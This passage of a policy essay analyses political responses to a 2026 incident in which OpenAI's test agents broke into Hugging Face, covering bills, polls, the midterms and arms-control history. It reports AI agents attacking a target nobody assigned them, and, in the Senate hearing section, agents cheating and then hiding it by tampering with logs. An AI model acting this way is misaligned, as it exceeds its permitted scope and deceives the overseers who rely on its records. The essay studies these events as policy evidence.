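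The other was a law that Trump signed on 3 December to speed up permits for energy and infrastructure projects. It requires new data centres to have plans to pay for the extra electricity they need or to build their own supply. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that Trump praised the bill as bipartisan and that the White House expects it to help companies build more data centres. It appears to be the bill that, according to Crowell & Moring, senators introduced in September and voted 73 to 25 to advance on 9 November. If so, a divided Washington took less than three months to pass an AI-related law that helped the industry build and addressed voters' worries about electricity bills.

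| What the US government did | Main examples | Effect on AI development by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | Kill Switch Act, FRONTIER Act, Kennedy's bill, ban on superintelligence, AI Safety Board | None, as Congress had passed none of them |
| Investigated | Hawley's inquiry into OpenAI | Pressure on OpenAI to explain itself |
| Promised | White House accord, Super Intelligence Force, Senate Democrats' agenda for 2027 | Depends on whether the people involved keep their word |
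| Put into force | Permitting law, rule on chips and remote access | Faster building at home, tighter limits on China |

### Was it loss of control, hacking or negligence?

People who considered the July breach serious disagreed about what had gone wrong. For this reason, the third premise of the warning-shot argument, that people would understand the incident as loss of control, was weak.

The case for calling the breach a loss of control is that the agents went somewhere nobody had sent them. The caucus's announcement makes this point and lists "loss of control over advanced systems" among the dangers of AI. But the term fits imperfectly. The agents were out of control while nobody at OpenAI was watching closely enough, though OpenAI could probably have stopped them if it had noticed them, and Hugging Face did stop them.

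Thierer sees something closer to ordinary hacking. He describes a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it", finding software flaws along the way. OpenAI had told the models to pursue advanced forms of attack, but his account leaves out the choice of target, which is what alarmed people. An instruction to attack a test system doesn't cover breaking into someone else's.

Consumer groups blamed OpenAI. Branch (2026), of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, calls the breach a "foreseeable governance failure" in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. He argues that OpenAI chose what the models would try to do, where they would do it and which safeguards to leave off. A letter to Senate leaders from Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups (ARI, 2026) similarly concludes that companies cannot be trusted to write their own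 safety rules. The letter also describes the risk as catastrophic and "plausibly existential", so it combines two of the explanations.

These explanations are compatible, since a company can be negligent in testing a system that is hard to control. But which one people emphasise affects the remedy. If the problem is hacking, governments need better cyber defences, and Hugging Face's chief executive argued for giving every defender broad access to AI. If it is negligence, they need audits, penalties and incident reports. Only loss of control gives officials a reason to limit what even careful companies build.

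| Measure | Main problem it addresses | Would it have covered the July breach? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Loss of control | Probably not, because the breach began in a test |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Corporate negligence | Perhaps, because its emergency orders can cover internal use |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Loss of control | Yes, if the unreleased model was above its compute threshold |
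| Reporting programme in the House defence bill | Faults in military AI | No, because it covers only the Defense Department |

The Sanders–Casar bill goes furthest. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill's pause would generally cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that developers could not even fine-tune those systems during the pause. The bill therefore treats the breach as evidence about the technology as well as about OpenAI.

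Obernolte treated the incident as a reason to build state capacity, saying it showed that the work of CAISI, the government's testing centre, was urgent. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. But the director who replaced Collin Burns resigned after a few months.

### Other governments

The European Union gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models on 2 August, soon after the breach, under a timetable set long before. Another EU law, which postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, came into force on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure. Neither date was chosen in response to the incident. The timing still shows the advantage of legislating before an incident, because the Commission could start enforcing a law in August, when Congress had not yet settled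 on a bill.

A British government update on AI, published on 7 September, listed no bill on frontier models. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which cannot force ministers to introduce legislation, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

China responded through diplomacy. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The channel could help in an emergency, but it does not limit what either country builds.

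### Did the warning shot fail?

A pessimist can make a strong case that the incidents failed as warning shots. They involved several leading companies, happened within a few months of each other and had witnesses. Members of both parties used the words "warning shot" in writing. Congress still went home, and the bill most closely associated with the breach contained an exception for it. The measures that did take effect helped American companies build faster and made it harder for Chinese companies to use American chips. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, said in November, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything," according to WFTV. He was talking about three years of work on AI, and the incidents happened only in the last few months of that period.

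The more hopeful view is that Congress has started work on legislation, which takes longer than five months. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democrats' leader, promises a comprehensive AI bill in 2027. Cruz hopes the parties will agree on catastrophic risk. Lieu is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and will have some influence over what the House votes on. Congress passed its oil spill law 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground. An AI law that took as long after the July disclosure would pass in December 2027.

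Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, argues that even under threat of a presidential veto, Congress could start with measures both parties like. He suggests rules to stop the theft of model weights, and thinks there may also be enough support for whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches. Congress could also attach provisions to bills it has to pass. He concedes that rules written to survive a veto might be too weak to be useful.

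Congress could also lose months deciding which committee should handle AI. Hickenlooper proposed a select committee on AI, and Van Hollen supported the idea of a joint committee. Cruz said taking the subject away from existing committees "makes no sense", and Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted details first. Some incoming committee leaders in the House were lobbying against a similar panel there. A new committee could give AI steady attention after news coverage declines, but its members would need time to hire staff and agree on its powers.

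Both views rest on a single, unusual case. Nobody died, and the affected companies kept running, so the incidents are weak evidence of how governments would react to a disaster. They happened under one American president, who was already hostile to regulation. The House was away for much of the autumn because of the election, and 135 days passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the signing of the permitting law. The election also makes the later activity hard to interpret. Democrats might have put AI on their agenda for 2027 because of data centres and jobs even if OpenAI's agents had stayed in their sandbox.

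The evidence so far is worse for plans that need a federal halt to frontier development than for plans that need incident reporting or outside audits. Reporting and audits gained supporters in both parties, and a law on either in 2027 would fit the hopeful view. A bill to impose a halt drew a few sponsors, but the incidents did not bring the president or most of Congress closer to supporting it. A halt would require a much more frightening event, a different government, or perhaps both.

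## How do voters respond when AI becomes a political issue?

If a halt needs a different government, voters have to elect one. Plan A relies on voters most openly, since it expects AI to dominate the 2028 presidential election. Plans of this kind assume that a frightened public will demand restraint, keep demanding it for years, and focus that demand on frontier development. Polls support the first assumption fairly well, but there is much less evidence for the other two.

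### What people say when pollsters ask

In an AP-NORC survey published on 8 October, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

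That last figure is less useful to a planner than it looks, because the question mentions a goal but not what people would have to give up to reach it. When pollsters mention trade-offs, the answers become more mixed. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September 2026. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that they wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A president who paused AI development unilaterally could not satisfy both wishes. A treaty that also slowed China might come closer, although under the MIRI draft these voters would still have to give up the American lead.

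The desire for slower progress also predates the incidents of 2026. In July 2023 YouGov asked 1,001 voters about AI on behalf of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72 per cent preferred to slow development down and 8 per cent to speed it up. Even if the sponsor's wording increased support for slowing down, a majority probably favoured it three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Congress still passed no law on frontier models, so the obstacle wasn't a lack of public agreement with the general idea.

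Opinion in other rich democracies is similar. Between 13 and 15 September 2026, Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada, France and the United States for Politico. It asked whether AI was already advanced enough and further development should pause, or whether work on more powerful models should continue because of the benefits. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, puts support for a pause at 45 to 51 per cent and support for continuing at 31 to 40 per cent, so a pause was ahead in all six countries. This question is a better test than one about human control because it gave people a reason to disagree, and support fell to about half. Among Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024, 44 per cent wanted a pause and 40 per cent did not. Nearly half of them also said the United States should not fall behind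 other countries in AI, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

People who want regulation may still doubt that their government can manage it. In a 2023 KPMG study cited by Axios, 49 per cent of Americans and 45 per cent of Britons were confident that their government could regulate AI, compared with 86 per cent of people in China. Some Chinese respondents may have been reluctant to criticise their government, but the American and British figures suggest that a weak regulator could lose public support early.

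### How AI ranks against other issues

Far fewer people make AI a priority. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) asked registered voters how important 16 issues were to their vote. AI came 11th, just behind gun policy, with 44 per cent calling it very important. The economy came first with 84 per cent. Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* describes another AP-NORC poll from October, in which about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress. About eight in ten wanted the cost of living to be a high priority, and about seven in ten wanted the same for ending the war with Iran.

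An issue can still influence politicians without being voters' top priority, because a minority that votes on that issue alone can matter more than a majority that only has an opinion about it. AI is also more important to supporters of the Democrats, who won in November. Pew found that 54 per cent of people backing Democratic candidates called it very important, compared with 34 per cent of those backing Republicans.

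This difference could become a problem for any plan that needs a decade of support from both parties. In the 2023 poll, three in four voters in each party thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. By October 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, but only about half of Republicans did. The questions differ, so these results don't prove that the parties have moved apart. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party had an advantage on AI, so both have a reason to compete for these voters.

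### Did the incidents of July change minds?

The best evidence would be a poll question about frontier AI, asked in the same words just before and just after the July 2026 breach. The clearest trends are instead in opinion about data centres, and they began earlier. In Marquette's polls of Wisconsin voters, reported in Straight Arrow's *Data centers could define the midterms*, the share who thought the costs of data centres outweighed the benefits rose from 55 per cent in October 2025 to 69 per cent in March 2026, and later to 76 per cent. Two-thirds of that increase came at least three months before the breach. Desjardins's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reports that national opposition in Annenberg's polls rose from 49 per cent early in 2026 to 61 per cent that summer.

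People may have noticed the break-ins. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 per cent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Fewer saw a high risk of many jobs disappearing (65 per cent) or of human extinction (33 per cent). But a single poll can't show how people would have answered in June.

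Experiments avoid this problem by deciding at random who receives a warning. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three with 10,800 participants in total. Some people read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without reducing their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried participants more. This is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems, but it doesn't show that the extra worry lasts.

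There is reason to expect public concern about AI to fade. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public alarm about a problem often declines once people realise what solving it would cost. A shutdown of frontier AI would severely test public concern, because voters would notice the loss of useful products and investment income every year but would not see the disaster they had avoided.

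### What the midterms showed

The November 2026 midterms were the first national election in which large numbers of American candidates campaigned on AI. The most quoted figure comes from NBC's exit poll. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 56 per cent of voters called data centres either "crucial" to their vote for Congress (23 per cent) or a "major" factor in it (33 per cent). It also reports that 76 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community.

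News reports disagree about what question the 56 per cent were answering. Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, while Lau and colleagues and Crowell & Moring say the question covered AI and data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) refers to "AI data centers" as a major factor for over half of voters. CBS may not be an independent source, because in 2025 the research company SSRS polled voters for several networks at once, including CBS News and NBC. Under any of these wordings, a voter worried only about electricity bills could have given the same answer as one who feared superintelligence.

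The figure also doesn't mean that 56 per cent of people chose a candidate because of AI, since voters can call many things a major factor, and the economy still mattered more. CBS News (2026) called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and found that most voters thought his tariffs had hurt the economy and his attack on Iran was wrong. An investment analyst quoted in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* thought it looked more like a referendum on AI. The exit polls fit CBS's description better, since prices and the president's record explain gains in places where nobody was planning a data centre.

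The ballot measures are better evidence, because people voted on a definite rule. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people where a project was already under way. The average margin was 49 percentage points, according to Trish (2026), in *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities*, and both strongly Republican and strongly Democratic towns voted for bans. Crowell & Moring's figure of more than 40 successful measures is slightly too high for that day. For the whole year, Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, cites a Ballotpedia count of 46 out of 47.

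But the places that voted were not a random sample, because people are more likely to organise a local vote where a project has already made them angry. Ohio alone had 21 of the measures. The measures also regulate buildings rather than models. A common one caps a site's power at 25 megawatts. If an H100 chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and networking, such a site could hold nearly 18,000 of them. At the chip speed and 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, they would take about 39 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations, the point at which the MIRI draft bans new training runs. Other measures last only 180 days. A Kansas measure described in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lasts ten years but bans only data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

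Enough local limits on data centres could still slow frontier AI as a side effect. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after promising a moratorium on building them, and Free Press Journal cites an estimate that the state has roughly a quarter of the US data-centre capacity due to open by 2030. But developers could move to other states. Restrictions also make existing sites more valuable, according to National Law Review, so they would do the least harm to companies that already have the most computing power.

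A few winning candidates wanted to restrict AI development as well as data centres. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, built his campaign on opposing local projects and also called for a pause in AI development. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from the same state, proposed banning superintelligence. He also said that officials should approve no more data centres until the country had federal guardrails, which would use local anger as leverage for national rules. But OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) found that data centres were not central to his appeal to voters. Both men won in a very good year for Democrats, so their victories show that candidates can win while holding these views, but not that the views attracted votes.

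### Why public anger may produce other rules

People oppose data centres mostly for reasons that have little to do with losing control of AI. In a survey of 1,000 adults in August 2026, 65 per cent opposed having one in their community. When asked to explain in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility bills, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Another 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry. One of these respondents wanted AI "proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale, which is close to the case for licensing. So some opponents of data centres want limits on frontier AI, but they are a minority.

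If Wlezien's model of salience is right, anger about electricity bills should fade once politicians make data centres pay for their own power, even if no company changes how it trains its models. December's permitting law takes this approach.

| What worries people | Rule that could satisfy them | Effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Bills, water and noise | Charges and limits for local sites | Higher costs, some delay |
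| Harm to children | Age checks and chatbot safeguards | Almost none |
| Lost jobs | Retraining, taxes, limits on replacing workers | Small, unless the limits cut revenue |
| Hacking by AI | Security standards and incident reports | Some, mainly during testing |
| Loss of control | Licences or compute limits | Direct |

The first three worries have a political advantage over loss of control. People can see a higher utility bill, and a parent can tell a congressional hearing what a chatbot said to a child. Legislators also have experience with utility prices and product safety. Loss of control has no comparable victims yet, and its remedies are unfamiliar and expensive. National Law Review accordingly gives children's online safety and chip export controls the best odds in the new Congress, and suggests that comprehensive AI legislation may not pass without a major incident.

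### Could job losses create the will to stop AI?

Some campaigners think unemployment could build the public support for stopping AI that safety warnings have not. They argue that a voter who loses a job to AI doesn't need to understand superintelligence to want AI stopped. Job losses would also affect people in every district and continue for years, whereas a break-in disappears from the news. The CBS/YouGov survey offers some support, because people who wanted the government to restrict AI were especially worried about jobs, and opinions about AI did not closely follow age or party.

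The main objection is that people who lose work usually want work or money, and a government can offer both without stopping AI. If AI makes companies much richer, a tax on their profits could pay for generous benefits, and the recipients would have a stake in AI's success. American manufacturing employment fell from about 17 million in 2000 to under 12 million in 2010. Economists still argue about how much trade and automation each contributed, but politicians mostly blamed trade, and the broad tariffs of 2018 did nothing to limit automation. A politician facing AI unemployment could likewise blame China or immigrants.

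AI might provoke a stronger reaction than factory robots did, because it threatens lawyers, programmers and civil servants, who are well organised and close to power. They could also lose their jobs within a few years instead of a decade. But the reaction may come too late for a plan to halt superintelligence. Mass unemployment in these professions would probably require AI that can do most office work, including much of AI research, so voters might demand a halt only after companies had built the systems it was meant to prevent. Voters could react sooner if they fear losing their jobs, and that fear is already widespread. So far, though, it has not made AI legislation a higher priority for most voters than food and fuel prices.

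## Does treating AI as a security threat lead to restraint or to racing?

Officials can act on a threat to national security with less public support than most policies need. Treating advanced AI as such a threat might therefore create political will even while voters care more about food and fuel prices. This could lead to restraint if officials fear AI itself, since they would then have a reason to stop companies from building it. But if they fear that China will build it first, they have a reason to help those companies.

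### How an issue becomes a security threat

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde call this process securitization. It has three steps:

1. A person with enough authority, such as a president or a general, declares that something threatens the survival of a "referent object". This is whatever the speaker wants to protect, usually the nation.
2. An audience accepts the claim. The audience may be the public, a legislature or a few senior officials.
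3. The government takes measures that the audience would not otherwise have tolerated, such as emergency spending, secrecy, detention without trial or war.

The size of a danger doesn't determine whether an audience will accept it as a security threat. More than 42,000 Americans died in road accidents in 2001 and almost 3,000 in the attacks of September 11, but only the attacks led to a war and new surveillance powers. Buzan and his colleagues generally saw securitization as a failure of ordinary politics, because an emergency cuts debate short.

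Buzan and Wæver later used the term "macrosecuritization" for cases in which the thing presented as under threat is larger than a nation, such as a civilisation or, in the cases most relevant here, all of humanity. A recent example is RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, an essay by the former British defence secretary Des Browne. He compares superintelligence to nuclear war and argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. Browne's background qualifies him to make this argument, but he was retiring from the House of Lords when he wrote the essay and had no power to order the measures he wanted.

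### Why humanity usually loses to the nation

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wrote his doctoral dissertation on why states so often fail to act against threats to all of humanity. According to the abstract, which appears on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, action depends mostly on whether the great powers agree, because no world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf. The powers' leaders may agree on extraordinary measures if they think mainly about protecting humanity, but if they think mainly about protecting their own nations, they fear their rivals more than the shared danger.

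Sears looked at ten attempts at macrosecuritization. Four concerned nuclear weapons (international control, proliferation, nuclear winter and a complete ban), and two concerned the climate. The others concerned biological weapons, the ozone hole, biodiversity and AI. He studied three of them closely: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014. In each he examined three influences on the great powers:

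- how stable the distribution of power between them was
- which groups at home had the power and motive to push one view of the threat
- what the leaders themselves believed.

On a generous count, four of the ten attempts at least partly succeeded: those on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) applies a stricter standard and concludes that no attempt on nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. The cases also overlap, since several involve the same governments and the Cold War. Sears's work is therefore better evidence about how great powers tend to behave than about the odds that an attempt on AI would succeed.

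It is also hard to tell whether the way leaders describe a threat changes what they do, because a government that has already decided to build a weapon will naturally talk about its rival. If the decision comes first, better arguments about the threat to humanity would change the government's speeches more than its policy.

### The Baruch Plan

The attempt to control atomic energy after Hiroshima shows how this happens. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission. The General Assembly created it in January 1946, in its first resolution.

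In March, an American group led by Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, head of a federal power company, published a plan developed with much help from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The group doubted that inspectors could police rival national programmes, so it proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. No country would then have a legitimate reason to operate such a plant, so inspectors who found a national one would not have to prove what it was for.

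President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan. Baruch kept the international authority but added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. On 14 June he told the commission that it must choose "between the quick and the dead". He spoke as if for humanity, but his terms favored the United States, which would give up its bombs only after the control system was working.

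The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order five days later. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then settle the details of control. The Soviet Union would keep its veto.

Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop work on its own bomb while the United States still had several. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have had to destroy its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

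Neither government waited for the result. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The United States exploded a bomb at Bikini Atoll 17 days after Baruch's speech. A month later Truman signed a law that stopped officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. The first Soviet reactor started up on 25 December. Five days later the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet consent.

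*My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, a summary by a scholar who builds on Sears, says that leading scientists and many politicians had called for international control, and some for a world government. But Truman was "only half persuaded" that the bomb called for such measures. This fits Sears's theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Stalin started his programme before anyone had offered him a plan, and he might have refused any version of it.

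AI is an easier case in one way, because nobody has superintelligence yet, so no government would have to give it up. But governments would again argue about who moves first. China could see the American lead in chips, which Plan A would preserve, much as the Soviet Union saw the American bombs.

### Did *Situational Awareness* help to create a race?

Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that "superintelligence is a matter of national security" and that the United States must win. His critics say the essay was a securitizing move, though he presented it as a forecast. By their count, it uses "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times, and it applies "existential" more often to the race with China than to the danger from AI. If enough officials believe a race has begun, they will fund one, and the forecast will come true partly because people read it.

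The critics also doubt Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make AI safe. Governments can keep racing after their original reason is gone. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, yet Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds as a result. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) adds that states came to rely on nuclear weapons because they thought these made war less frequent. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that the routines of deterrence also give nuclear states a stable sense of who they are, which makes them reluctant to disarm. A government that won an AI race might also find many reasons to keep racing.

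Aschenbrenner's defenders reply that if China really is racing, saying so is a description, and silence would only leave the United States unprepared. They also argue that his claims should be judged by whether they are true, not by how officials might use them. Finally, they say he can't have started the rivalry, because the United States imposed broad controls on exports of AI chips to China in October 2022, 20 months before he published. This last point is the strongest. The congressional commission asked for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme five months after the essay came out, but it had been worrying about Chinese technology for two decades. The essay probably gave officials new language for an existing rivalry and made it easier to connect that rivalry with superintelligence.

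Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh had warned about such language in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which distinguished three dangers. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it encourages people to see other countries as enemies and makes cooperation look naive. If a real race follows, developers may cut corners on safety. And if somebody wins, they may have far too much power. The paper recommended presenting AI as a shared project with benefits for everyone.

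The "missile gap" is a good example of their first danger. In the 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy said the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, but it had only a handful. The United States still went on to build about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union later built a huge force of its own.

AI is a less clear case. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a later chapter by Ó hÉigeartaigh titled "The most dangerous fiction". By late 2026 the American half of the race was real, since the president and his treasury secretary both said the country was in one. It is much less certain whether China's leaders are racing towards superintelligence or mainly want useful AI for their factories and armed forces.

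### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept two assumptions that supporters of a race often make, and argue that these are reasons not to race.

The first assumption is that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman say that a race would then increase three risks:

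- War between great powers. If China believed that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage, it would have a strong reason to attack while it still could. The reverse is also true.
- Loss of control. A system powerful enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state would also be dangerous to its owner, and a government in a hurry would have less time to make it safe.
- Damage to liberal democracy. Whoever commanded a system that no foreign army could resist might not have to obey courts or voters at home either.

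A state that cares most about survival should therefore prefer mutual restraint to a race, even a race it expects to win. This makes the situation a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Some illustrative scores show the difference, where a higher score is better for the government that receives it.

| Outcome for one government | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
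| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | 1 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, racing in the prisoner's dilemma scores one point more on average than holding back, whatever p is. In the trust dilemma, holding back scores 4p + (1 − p) on average and racing scores 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better if p is above 50 per cent. Inspections could help a great deal in the trust dilemma, because they give each side a reason to raise its estimate of p.

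A speech about losing to China and a speech about losing control of AI can push the same government in opposite directions, even if the technology hasn't changed. If officials come to see being left behind as a national catastrophe and lower its score from 1 to −6, they need to be about 89 per cent sure that the rival will hold back before they do so themselves. If they instead become more afraid of AI and lower the score for a shared race from 2 to 1, holding back is never the worse choice.

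Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. But *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a much gloomier result by assuming that the winner takes nearly everything. The disagreement is mostly about whether winning alone is better than nobody building superintelligence.

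The weakest part of *The Manhattan Trap* is its assumption that leaders expect AI to bring a decisive advantage and put their country's survival first. Leaders needn't do either. A president who expects a large advantage, but not a decisive one, has a reason to race and much less reason to fear a Chinese attack. Leaders may also care more about their own position than their country's survival. And a government can agree that a race is dangerous but think that its own scientists will manage the danger. The argument works best against people like Aschenbrenner, who expect superintelligence to be decisive even against nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* identifies Taiwan as the most likely place for a war between the US and China to start, and argues that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

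### When security fears produced restraint

Security concerns have also led governments to limit dangerous weapons. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and years of public alarm about radioactive fallout. The United States and the Soviet Union could each detect such tests from outside the other's territory. They left out underground tests partly because they could not agree on inspections, with the Americans asking for at least seven a year and the Soviets offering no more than three. Both then conducted hundreds more underground tests.

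The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has a better record than many people expected. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and the number today is nine. The great powers agreed to the treaty because each new nuclear state would make all of them less safe. But they mainly restrained other countries and kept their own weapons.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was more demanding because it banned a whole class of weapons. President Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might give poorer countries a cheap way to threaten the United States. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that people have long regarded biological weapons as indiscriminate because nobody can control them. But the convention had no inspections, and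 the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing.

In all three cases, the great powers showed restraint while still viewing security in national terms. They held back when they feared an accident, a disease or a third country at least as much as they feared each other, and when what they gave up was not very valuable to them.

| Case | What governments feared most | Value of what the great powers gave up | Could they check? | Result |
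|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Each other | Very high | Only with access to Soviet territory | No agreement |
| Test ban, 1963 | Fallout and accidental escalation | Moderate | Yes, from outside | Tests moved underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | More nuclear states | Low, as they kept their own bombs | Partly, with inspectors | Few new nuclear states |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Spread of a cheap weapon | Low, in American eyes | No | Soviet Union cheated |
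| Limits on frontier AI, 2026 | Each other, and AI to a lesser degree | Very high | Partly, by tracking chips | No agreement |

The last row looks most like the first. That could change if military leaders came to see advanced AI the way they saw germ weapons. A general has little use for a weapon that picks its own targets, as the agents OpenAI was testing in July did when they attacked Hugging Face. An incident that made AI look unreliable would then do more to encourage restraint than one that made it look powerful.

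A humanity-wide emergency would also have dangers. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) questions whether the policy Sears wanted would safeguard humanity or globalise power. If humanity's survival justified any measure, the strongest states could invoke it to coerce the rest.

### The Senate hearing of 30 September

American politicians often move from one fear to the other within the same discussion. On 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". In that title, the nation is what needs protecting, but the threat is AI agents. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to appear.

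The witnesses focused on loss of control. Chris Painter, president of METR, said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in its test. Some found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, including by interfering with logs. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, told senators, "These are our warning shots". When one senator asked how far AI was from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret, Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months", because researchers had seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

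After Daniel Kokotajlo described companies putting AI in charge of building more AI, the discussion turned to China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, said lawmakers were "between a rock and a hard place", because slowing down could put the country at a disadvantage if China did not follow. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government would let rogue agents loose in its own economy, given how tightly it controls the internet.

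Gallego's argument matters because it makes China look less like a reckless rival and more like a government with the same problem. It doesn't prove that Beijing would accept a treaty, because China could strictly control its own agents and still want to overtake the United States.

The split did not follow party lines, and it concerned only the more ambitious policies. Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their systems caused, and Paul Ohm, a law professor, urged lawmakers to consider strict liability for deaths, injuries and damage to critical infrastructure. Congress can impose such liability without Chinese consent, though a company could still complain that liability would slow it down. On the day of the hearing, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

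### The "super intelligence" dialogue

Five days before the hearing, Xi Jinping had ended a three-day visit to Washington. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. President Trump had started calling AI in general "super intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like the name. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording".

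An opinion article in Talking Points Memo argues that the name "superintelligence" turns a warning into a goal. Campaigners used the word for a future danger, while Trump's executive order applies it to technology that already exists. When a president says that superintelligence has arrived and that America leads in it, the word sounds like good news.

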